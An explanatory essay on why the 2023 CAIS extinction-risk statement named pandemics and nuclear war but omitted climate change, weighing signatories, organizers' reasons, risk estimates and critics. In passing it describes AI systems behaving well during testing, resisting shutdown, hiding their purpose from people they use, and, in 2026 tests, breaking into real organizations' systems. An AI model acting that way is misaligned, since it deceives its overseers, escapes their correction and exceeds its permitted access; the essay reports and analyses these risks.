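# Why the 2023 CAIS statement on AI extinction risk named pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change

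## The sentence, its signatories and what the organizers said about it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, founded CAIS after earning a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. The full statement is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of AI scientists, company heads and public figures signed it.

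The Statement does not mention climate change. This is a little surprising, since governments have negotiated over it for decades and several signers work on it full time.

On its overview page about AI risks, the Center for AI Safety describes four ways AI could lead to catastrophe. People could use AI to do deliberate harm, such as designing a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. Countries and companies racing each other could give machines more and more control, including over weapons. A laboratory could have an accident or lose a dangerous system to thieves. An AI system could come to pursue goals its makers never intended, behave well during testing, and resist attempts to shut it down.

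People in the field use different terms for catastrophes of different severity. Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A global catastrophe kills or impoverishes a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who could recover. A war that killed half the people on Earth would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors never rebuilt. The Center for AI Safety puts great weight on that difference. It argues that because "extinction is forever", developers should go slowly until the existential risk from AI is negligible, which it defines as under 0.001% per century.

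In a short preamble to the Statement, the Center for AI Safety said that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many risks from AI, but that people still found it hard to speak up about the most severe ones. The sentence was meant to "open up discussion" and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously. When an opinion is common knowledge, each person who holds it knows that others do too, and so runs less risk in saying it aloud. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who helped start the project, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction from AI had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks made a similar point on launch day, when he told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that the letter was a "coming-out"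 for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

This purpose is relevant to the omission of climate change. CAIS wanted people to talk about AI, and the sentence mentions pandemics and nuclear war to give the reader a sense of scale. Nobody at CAIS presented it as a survey of the world's gravest problems.

### What the words commit a signer to

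The Statement uses the word "extinction" only for AI. It calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", a phrase it leaves undefined. The phrase was stock wording at CAIS. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on launch day, gives the organization's mission as reducing "societal-scale risk from AI". The word "other" puts extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, so the class must be broad. COVID-19 was a pandemic that killed millions of people but never came close to ending the species. If that is enough to count as a societal-scale risk, climate change is one too on almost any reading.

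The wording does not exclude climate change. If the drafters wanted to name only dangers that could kill everyone, "pandemics" was too broad a term, because it covers natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones.

The Statement introduces pandemics and nuclear war with "such as", which leaves the list open, so a signer who thought climate change the worst danger of all could sign without contradicting themselves. But readers guess what the two examples have in common and use that guess to decide what else belongs on the list.

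"Alongside" is weaker than it sounds, because it makes reducing AI risk a global priority without ranking it against the others. The grammar is also a bit loose, since "mitigating" is an activity but the sentence groups it with "other societal-scale risks". The sentence is most naturally read as a claim about effort, not probability: governments should work on AI risk as they work on pandemics and nuclear war. The German broadcaster DW, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, remarked that the sentence didn't say what the risks were, how severe the signers thought they were or who should deal with them.

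Much of this caution was missing from the publicity. CAIS headed its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which makes a claim about size that the Statement does not make and omits pandemics. Roose wrote that the industry leaders wanted AI treated as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Anyone who learned of the Statement from a headline saw the risks compared by size, and the choice of which dangers to name matters much more in that kind of comparison.

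At least one signer paid more attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than to the claim about extinction. Two days after the launch, Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, published something close to a retraction, titled *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He wrote that he believes AI poses a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, serious but no cause for panic, and that he had taken the Statement to mean this. He does not believe that AI threatens human extinction, and the headlines about extinction surprised him. He had thought, "yeah, I would put those three in the same bucket", and had considered it a low bar to ask for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. He wrote that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

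Schneier's misreading shows that the examples could lead a careful reader to overlook the most important word in the sentence, though it doesn't tell us how the other signers read it. He traced his idea of the bucket to a talk he had given a month earlier on new and dangerous technologies, which listed the internet, AI, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. Climate change would fit awkwardly in that list because it is a side effect of many old technologies, not the product of one new one. Schneier did not draw that conclusion himself, and nothing suggests that the drafters had his bucket in mind.

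### Who signed

Roose reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed the statement at launch. Later in 2023, a TIME profile of Hendrycks put the number at more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders. CAIS checked each name by email or personal contact.

The best-known signatories came from the field of AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CAIS pointed out in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed.

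CAIS also sought signatories well beyond computer science. It highlighted philosophers, legal scholars, economists, physicists and "pandemic scientists, nuclear scientists, and climate scientists", and its list of notable signatories gave a single line to "Professors who study pandemics, climate change, and nuclear technology". CAIS grouped these three fields together when describing the Statement's supporters, but the Statement itself names pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change.

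The full list of signatories on the Center for AI Safety's website includes people known for their work on climate. Alan Robock is a distinguished professor of climate science at Rutgers University, and Andrew Revkin directed an initiative on communication and sustainability at Columbia University's Climate School. The most famous is Bill McKibben, the environmental writer and campaigner. He told David Meyer that after 35 years of ignored climate warnings, he hoped to see one such challenge met in time (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, 2023). The list also includes Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Angela Kane, once the United Nations' senior official for disarmament.

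The signatures from people who work on climate change show that the omission did not stop them from signing. They don't show that the signatories approved of it, because the sentence they accepted makes no claim about climate change. The signatures also make it unlikely that CAIS simply forgot about the subject, at least by the time it was collecting names and writing its press release.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament in September 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech the following month. Both repeated its pairing of AI with pandemics and nuclear war unchanged.

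### The reasons on record

Hendrycks did explain why the text was so short. In March 2023 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few of them came from the leading AI companies. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". People can refuse to sign a letter because they disagree with a specific demand in it.

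The Statement contains no policy demands. Hendrycks told Meyer that in longer statements the core message can get lost, and that "people might object to small details". He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". The aim was to unite experts who shared a general worry about powerful AI but disagreed about the particular risks or the remedies. The text went first to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and from there to the AI companies, where some employees also signed.

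This explanation of the Statement's form is convincing, and the list of signers suggests that the method worked. It is much less helpful in explaining the omission of climate change. "Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war" would have brought the sentence to 24 words, and the two extra words would not have obscured the message. The remark about small details is more promising. Each example gives potential signers another thing to object to, and someone who was happy to compare AI with nuclear war might have balked at climate change, either because they doubted that it belonged in a sentence about extinction or because they disliked its politics. This is an inference, though, since Hendrycks was talking about long letters and lists of policies, and he doesn't discuss the choice of examples in either interview.

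The press release comes closer, because it puts both of the chosen examples to use. Nuclear weapons supply the model of scientists who see a danger coming. It quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb, and then Hendrycks, who wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. Nuclear weapons also supply the model of a political answer. The world "has successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war", Hendrycks told the Center for AI Safety's readers, and AI needs "the same level of effort". (That goes further than "alongside", and it is probably the nearest thing to an official gloss on the word.)

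Hendrycks said pandemics were "not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and concluded that it was not too early to set up institutions to keep AI from catching the world off guard in the same way.

Climate change would have served neither purpose very well. By 2023 the public had known about it for a generation, so it could not illustrate surprise, and few people would have called it a great success of international cooperation. This fits the Statement's choice of examples, but the press release is poor evidence of why anyone chose them, because a press office writes its release around an existing text and will find a use for whatever examples the text contains. Had the sentence said "climate change and nuclear war", Hendrycks could have talked about scientists whose early warnings the world was slow to heed.

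### Climate change elsewhere in CAIS's material

CAIS had no general objection to mentioning AI and climate change together. Two answers in the FAQ at the end of its overview page on AI risks mention climate change.

The Center for AI Safety argues against waiting until machines match human abilities to address AI risks. It says that, "like climate change and COVID-19", the problem calls for prevention, since the consequences may be irreversible by the time they appear. Climate change serves here as an example of a danger made worse by delay, as the pandemic does in the press release.

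CAIS also answers a question about whether warning of extinction from AI draws attention away from harms already under way. It says society can handle both, just as it can work on climate change and nuclear war at once. Hendrycks replied to the same complaint at the launch with "yes/and", not "either/or". CAIS's answer presents climate change alongside nuclear war as worth prioritizing, roughly as the Statement might have done.

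In the page's conclusion, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) warns that AI could amplify "other existential risks", such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, great power conflict, totalitarianism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Climate change is absent, though the list had room for it. CAIS also didn't limit the list to things that might kill everyone. Totalitarianism qualifies only under the wider definition of existential risk, and a cyberattack on a power grid would normally fall well short of even that definition.

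CAIS may regard climate change as a serious problem but not an existential one. The two answers and the conclusion are consistent with that view, which would also explain the Statement. But the list is of dangers that AI could make worse, and climate change may be missing because its link to AI is less direct than that of a designed pathogen or an automated weapon. The page is also undated and uses the word "existential" where the Statement uses "societal-scale", so it can't be taken as a record of what the drafters were thinking in May 2023.

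The idea of using a single sentence came from Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, who thought it would draw a broader consensus than a full letter. Krueger told the Canadian committee, "I initiated a statement". A week after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* described the text as "written by the Center for AI Safety". Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed the form and CAIS settled the wording, but neither shows who picked pandemics and nuclear war, or whether anyone proposed a third example that was rejected.

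A search found no direct explanation from CAIS, Hendrycks or Krueger of why the Statement leaves out climate change. Neither the preamble nor the press release mentions the omission. Hendrycks did not address it in his launch-day remarks to Fortune and the New York Times. Krueger repeated the sentence to the committee with both of its examples but did not explain how they were chosen.

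## The case for leaving climate change out

CAIS has not given its reasons, so the arguments for leaving climate change out come from people who do not speak for it. Many appeared within days of the launch on internet forums used by people who worry about AI. Most of the commenters admired the Statement, and some thought the omission wise.

### Warming is unlikely to kill everyone

The simplest defense is that the Statement is about extinction, which climate change probably won't cause. The commenters who made this argument still thought warming was harmful. One pointed out that economists who study the damage argue over percentage points of world output, which would be a terrible loss but far short of extinction. Another complained that people already cause confusion by calling climate change an existential risk.

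Published research mostly supports leaving climate change out. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate nearly all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Severe warming could kill enormous numbers of people through drought, flooding, famine and disease, but it is hard to see how it would reach everyone.

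In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the Statement, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI with goals that conflict with ours, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. These figures cover permanent collapse as well as extinction, and Ord meant them only as rough orders of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork, and notes that critics find the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high.

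Ord's estimates don't justify naming nuclear war but not climate change, since he considers AI a hundred times as dangerous as either. He knew of no scientific pathway by which an all-out nuclear war with existing arsenals would end the species. Among pandemics, only engineered ones are anywhere near AI in his estimates, and natural ones, which the Statement's word "pandemics" also covers, are a tenth as dangerous as climate change.

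ÓhÉigeartaigh's review supports the same conclusion. He knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. Nuclear war would kill the most people through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. One team of modelers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people this way, while another expects much less soot. Even the more pessimistic estimate leaves a few billion survivors. Vasco Grilo, who criticized Ord's figures online, put the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, though another reader objected that nobody can be that sure. If Grilo is even roughly right, nuclear war does not belong on a list of extinction risks.

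Ord revisited his estimates in a 2024 talk and thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, which slightly supports the decision to leave it out. Emissions were on course to stay well below the worst case that many of the direst predictions assumed. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The old range left about a one-in-six chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility.

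Nuclear risk, however, had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was close to expiring, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn its support. For pandemics and AI, Ord saw changes in both directions.

Most of this had happened by May 2023, so someone drafting the Statement could reasonably have ranked nuclear war a little above climate change. But Ord said that none of his figures had changed much, and a small gap between two risks of around 1 in 1,000 is a weak reason to name one and omit the other. A reader of the talk also pointed out that the UN panel now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it used to, which offsets some of the good news.

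A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, explained that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone, and they did not count catastrophes that the species would survive.

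They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone because people live too far apart, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the farmland.

The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and the AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could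 wipe out humanity* (2025).

Speeding up ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave humans nowhere to live. The RAND researchers, quoted in The Sociable, called this "a true extinction threat" but were unsure what AI would add to it.

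Vermeer thinks none of this could happen by accident. An AI would have to intend to cause human extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after the people maintaining it had died.

The study only partly supports defending the Statement's examples on grounds of extinction, because its findings support including pathogens but not nuclear war. The clearest threat it identifies is a secret chemical attack that would heat the planet, which is not what people mean by climate change. On ordinary warming, Vermeer agrees with the forum commenters.

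The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that RAND set the wrong test for AI, because a conqueror seldom needs to kill everybody. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could kill everyone later, by any means and at any speed. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't support naming nuclear war beside AI, because a nuclear winter can't plan a second attack on the survivors any more than a hotter atmosphere can.

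Some researchers think experts are too relaxed about extreme warming. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that its worst outcomes, including extinction, remain "dangerously unexplored", as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports. Based on one climate model, a type of low cloud could break up at 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times the present level, and add another 8°C of warming. The modelers stress how uncertain this is, and lower emissions make such concentrations less likely, but nobody has ruled it out.

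Climate change could also do harm by contributing to other disasters. One commenter imagined deadly heatwaves in India worsening tensions with Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons. Estimates that treat each danger separately can easily miss chains of events like this. ÓhÉigeartaigh takes these chains seriously but still considers total extinction a very high bar, even for several catastrophes combined.

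But the argument for counting nuclear war as an extinction risk is indirect in the same way. Nuclear war probably wouldn't cause human extinction by itself, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with whatever came next. If that is enough to list nuclear war alongside AI, it should count for climate change too.

### Sudden dangers and slow ones

One commenter was glad that CAIS had not mentioned climate change, because AI seemed to them much more like biological and nuclear weapons. It involved few actors, it was not yet deeply embedded in daily life, and in many scenarios the disaster would be abrupt and close to all-or-nothing, whereas warming is long and gradual. The commenter feared that people would misread a comparison with climate change or dismiss it for irrelevant reasons.

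The case for leaving climate change out has some merit, because climate change involves far more actors than nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so an agreement among nine governments could cover every warhead, and only a small number of companies build the most advanced AI. Greenhouse gases come from the way billions of people heat their homes, travel and eat. When a commenter asked about the ozone layer, someone replied that it had been too easy a problem to make a good comparison, because substitutes for the harmful chemicals already existed and regulators had to reach only a couple of hundred factories. Ozone depletion was also an environmental problem, which suggests that the number of actors matters more than whether the danger comes from a weapon or from pollution.

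Climate change also acts far more slowly than a nuclear war, which could cause most of its deaths within a few years. *Climate Change and Longtermism* (Halstead, 2022) puts the most likely rise in sea level this century at 75 centimeters on current policy, and the rise over 10,000 years at 10 meters.

Pathogens also resemble AI in how they are researched, and one commenter thought this made them the better comparison. In some experiments, scientists make viruses more dangerous, promise that society will benefit, and ask the public to trust them not to let anything escape. Critics say AI companies make a similar promise and ask for similar trust. Ordinary warming involves no risk like that of a laboratory leak.

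But the Statement names "pandemics", not "engineered pandemics", and natural ones don't fit the contrast. They are sudden, but nobody needs to start one, and they spread through work, school, travel and family visits. Controlling COVID-19 meant changing how almost everyone lived. In that respect, a natural pandemic is much more like climate change than nuclear war. Even with engineered pathogens, the number of possible actors is growing. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that advances in biology are reducing the cost and skill required, and may eventually enable small groups to cause a global catastrophe.

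AI may not belong with the sudden dangers either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risks from AI. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up until society can no longer cope. CAIS itself worries about rival countries and companies giving machines more and more control, which sounds gradual. Climate change would have been a better comparison for that danger than nuclear war.

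### Keeping the coalition together

Other commenters worried mainly about how people would react if CAIS included climate change in the sentence. One expected attacks from both sides of American politics, because the left would take the comparison as proof that the signers did not care enough about climate change, and people on the right would conclude that AI risk was as fake and political as they thought climate change was. Another thought leaving it out was the right tactic, because the statement was meant to win wide support and many people would refuse to treat AI as being as serious a risk as climate change.

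This is outsiders' inference. Nothing on record shows that CAIS considered adding climate change and decided it was too divisive.

The worry that mentioning climate change would put off the right is plausible. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, found that voters strongly associate the words "climate" and "climate change" with Democrats and suggested dropping both terms, according to an account reproduced on MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. Its advice came after the Statement and concerned election campaigns, but an organization that wanted support from both parties had the same problem in 2023.

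Leaving climate change out did less to protect CAIS from people who object to comparing AI risk with climate change. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* quotes a critic who objected to putting existential risk from AI on the same level as climate change and pandemics, even though CAIS had not mentioned climate change. Naming it might have drawn more complaints of this kind.

Pandemics are a problem for the tactical explanation too. Ord observed that the response to COVID-19 became more and more polarized along existing national and political lines. By May 2023 Americans had spent three years fighting over masks, lockdowns and vaccines. If the drafters were avoiding partisan subjects, they could safely name nuclear war but had reason to leave out pandemics.

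It is also hard to say who would have refused to sign. A climate scientist who expected headlines to treat the sentence as a ranking might have hesitated. McKibben had already drawn the parallel between the two problems and would probably have signed either version. CAIS still had good reason to avoid even a small risk, because losing a few company heads or famous scientists would have hurt it more than irritating some readers.

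The commenters had no data. One pointed out that nobody knew whether mentioning climate change in this kind of appeal helps or hurts, or by how much, and that it would be cheap to find out with surveys or experiments. Others were just as confident that the omission had put people off.

### Which criteria give the published list?

The table applies each criterion to each danger. It separates natural from engineered pandemics because their answers often differ. The answers are judgments based on the evidence above, and some are debatable.

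| Criterion | Nuclear war | Natural pandemics | Engineered pandemics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could plausibly kill everyone directly | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Existential risk of at least 1 in 1,000 this century (Ord) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could cause a global catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would do most of its harm within a few years | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
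| A few actors could cause it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Unlikely to divide potential signers by party | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |

By Ord's figures, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 for extinction risk would put engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change on the list. A threshold high enough to exclude climate change would also exclude nuclear war, leaving only engineered pandemics.

If the test is global catastrophe, climate change qualifies along with AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The US Congress applied a similar test when it asked for an official assessment, carried out by RAND (2024), of threats that could cause "significant harm to human civilization". According to AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, Congress named six areas: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe changes to the climate, nuclear war, severe pandemics both natural and synthetic, and supervolcanoes. The Statement's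 phrase "societal-scale risks" seems closer to this standard than to strict extinction. People in AI often blur the two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when they estimate the odds of "doom", some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

Speed is the only criterion that produces exactly the published list, because it includes both natural and engineered pandemics and excludes climate change. The number of actors comes close if "pandemics" meant engineered ones, which CAIS does name elsewhere. Political caution explains the list only if whoever drafted it thought the disputes over COVID-19 would not carry over to a sentence about AI.

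A criterion that fits the list is weak evidence of what the drafters were thinking. Three dangers that can each be included or left out make only eight possible lists, so a criterion can easily match the actual one by luck, and the commenters already knew the list when they proposed their criteria. The drafters may not have used a criterion at all. In May 2023, three years after COVID-19 began and a year into a war in which Russia was making nuclear threats, pandemics and nuclear war were probably the first two disasters to come to mind.

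## The case against leaving climate change out

Few of the Statement's critics made the omission of climate change their main complaint. Most gave it a sentence or two while making an objection about AI, and they disagreed about what was wrong with it.

### Urgency

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published a rebuttal, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the day the Statement was launched. They argued that only problems that are urgent as well as important should be called a "global priority". As they saw it, the world was still in a pandemic, and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Catastrophic climate change, which the Statement did not mention, "has very likely already begun". They asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing.

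Lazar and colleagues argued that AI was a less urgent danger than climate change, pandemics or nuclear war, but they did not ask CAIS to add climate change to the Statement. If urgency is the test, climate change belongs there more than nuclear war does, because it was already happening and nuclear war had not begun.

They also argued that anyone who believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should want the company heads to shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. But they suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, they said, priority should go to the harms AI was already causing and to the danger from reckless or malicious people using AI, which would arrive long before any danger from AI acting alone.

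A technologist who had taken a sabbatical to study the subject wrote a point-by-point reply. He argued that people can recover from inequality or concentrated power, but not from extinction. He also thought the danger was urgent. Demis Hassabis expected AI with the full range of human abilities within a decade, Geoffrey Hinton within 20 years and Sam Altman before 2050. He thought urgency also depends on how hard a problem is, and that this might be the hardest humanity had faced. A company that shut down its data centres alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival, he argued, so governments would have to act together, as they do on nuclear matters through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

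The reply does not mention climate change. Its argument about recovery implies that warming is a lower priority than extinction from AI, but it implies the same about pandemics and nuclear war, which humanity would probably survive too. The argument about lead time is better. The best time to deal with a slow danger is well before it does damage, and climate change is the obvious example, so whether a catastrophe has already started is a poor guide to where effort is needed.

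Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who volunteered to help construct the Statement and collect signatures, compared AI with climate change in print within three months of its release. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (August 2023), they wrote that 20 years is a short time and that people discussing the climate crisis regularly think about effects that far ahead. They did not say why the Statement doesn't mention climate change.

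The premise that the danger was distant looks much weaker now than it did in 2023. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. That year OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. Breaking into a company's computers is very far from killing everyone, and in Anthropic's case a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Still, it is hard to argue that AI could act outside its makers' control only after an unforeseeable breakthrough.

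Narayanan later gave a different reason for calm. *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but still behaves like earlier technologies, with inequality among its likely harms. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to catastrophes. They argue that drastic measures based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their view allows for rapid progress, so such progress doesn't refute it. The break-ins are harder to reconcile with it, though a supporter could say that they call for better security, which is a form of resilience.

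*Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, from Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, similarly summarizes the 2023 essay as an argument that the best way to avoid existential risk is to build up research on the better-understood risks of concrete AI systems. On that account, the essay's disagreement with the Statement was more about method than about whether extinction matters.

None of this affects what Lazar and colleagues said about climate change, which is no less urgent than it was in 2023, even if AI has become more urgent.

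### The wrong list

Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, wrote that the continuing risk of extinction from climate change was "notable in its absence". He guessed that the drafters knew people would not care even about the end of humanity unless somebody publicized it well.

Downes assumes that climate change could cause extinction, which most researchers doubt. His guess about publicity also doesn't explain the omission well. CAIS wanted attention, but climate change was already a well-known cause, and naming it would hardly have reduced the attention the statement received.

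Downes made a better point in passing, that reducing the risk of extinction from anything should be a global priority. If so, the Statement needed no examples. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" is a complete sentence, and without a list, nobody could have complained about an omission. CAIS added the rest to tell readers how seriously to take that sentence. In that sense, Downes was right that the examples are there for their effect on the public.

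Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, listed pandemics, climate change and asteroids as threats to large parts of humanity, and counted AI as part of the solution. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023), he called AI a critical part of the response to climate change and pandemics. He gave the example of ClimaX, a Microsoft model that helps scientists understand weather and climate. He said that anyone studying how AI raises some catastrophic risks should also work out how much it lowers others.

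Ng's objection and the Statement are partly about different risks. A threat to large parts of humanity is a global catastrophe, and climate change is plainly one. The Statement is about AI killing everyone. Warming could be as deadly as Ng feared without making extinction from AI any less likely, and a signer could accept every item on his list. Ng's list also omits a major threat, nuclear war, which could kill billions of people.

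Ng also rejected the claim about extinction. A week after the launch, he wrote in a letter to readers, *Existential Risk?* (2023), that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. But he respected Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and promised to talk to people who disagreed with him. By December he had spoken with many of the leading voices, and he told the senators, "I just don't get it".

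He offered them a rough calculation for the next 100 years. First, a leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity. (In Ng's example, somebody asks it to reduce carbon emissions and it decides that the best way is to get rid of people.) He put the chance of this below 1 in 1,000. Other AI systems would then have to fail to notice or stop it, which he put below 1 in 100. Finally, the first system would need the means to kill everyone, again below 1 in 100. Multiplying the three gives a chance below 1 in 10 million.

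Ng meant this to illustrate a method and called his assumptions debatable. But the figure shows how far apart the two sides are. It is a hundred times lower than the risk CAIS would accept as negligible, and a million times lower than Toby Ord's estimate, though Ord was not counting extinction alone. The second step of the calculation is probably the weakest. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw in one may well be in the others, which would make them poor guards. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction.

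If Ng is right, adding climate change would not have fixed the Statement, because AI is what doesn't belong in it. His point about AI as a solution is easier to reconcile with the signers' goal of reducing the risk of extinction, since it is hard to see how a weather model would add to that risk. The Center for AI Safety accepts that AI's benefits could justify its risks if those risks were negligible. It adds that the risks from AI are global, unlike the local side effects of a new drug.

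### Attention and motive

The most common complaint that Brauner and Chan heard about the Statement was that warning of extinction from AI distracts from harms already under way. Most versions of this complaint did not concern climate. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, listed the real harms as discrimination, surveillance, data theft, the exploitation of workers and the pollution of the information ecosystem. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* named mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, among others.

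Some critics thought that talk of extinction hid AI's contribution to climate change. Some people also worried that AI would compete with the climate movement for public concern.

In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the Statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it distracted people from concrete harms, including "fueling climate collapse with resource consumption." TRPlane's news report *OpenAI's Altman and other AI giants back warning about extinction risk* also listed the energy used to train AI among neglected problems.

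Sasha Luccioni, the climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, posted charts showing that Google's emissions from electricity had more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, and wondered whether large language models such as Google's chatbot Bard had contributed. Bard itself can't have, because Google did not release it until 2023, though the company was already training and using other language models. Luccioni also told Vice that it was misleading to put AI on the same level as climate change, because climate change and pandemics were already hurting millions of people, while the danger of AI destroying humanity was "very hypothetical".

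Several critics thought the distraction was deliberate. Luccioni said the warning let companies like OpenAI steer the public away from questions about data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce. Meyer thought the lack of detail suited company heads, since the statement made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything. Ng told the senators that large companies stood to gain from stirring up fear, because the resulting licensing rules would keep smaller competitors out.

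Brauner and Chan answered that most of the signers, including themselves, were academics who did not work for the industry. One forum commenter thought this excused professors too easily, since they could sign a warning about extinction without changing how their own work contributed to nearer problems. That is a fair point, but it applies poorly to a climate scientist like Alan Robock. Neither Baker nor Luccioni suggested that CAIS had left out climate change to spare AI companies awkward questions about their electricity use, and an organization with that aim would probably not have publicized its climate scientists in a press release.

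Bill McKibben had more to lose than almost any other signer if AI drew attention away from climate change. Meyer asked him why he had signed despite that risk. McKibben answered that after decades of ignored climate warnings, he hoped to see one such challenge met in time. That is a good reason to act early on AI, but it doesn't address whether doing so might take attention from climate change. He presumably thought the risk to his own cause was small or worth taking, though he didn't say which.

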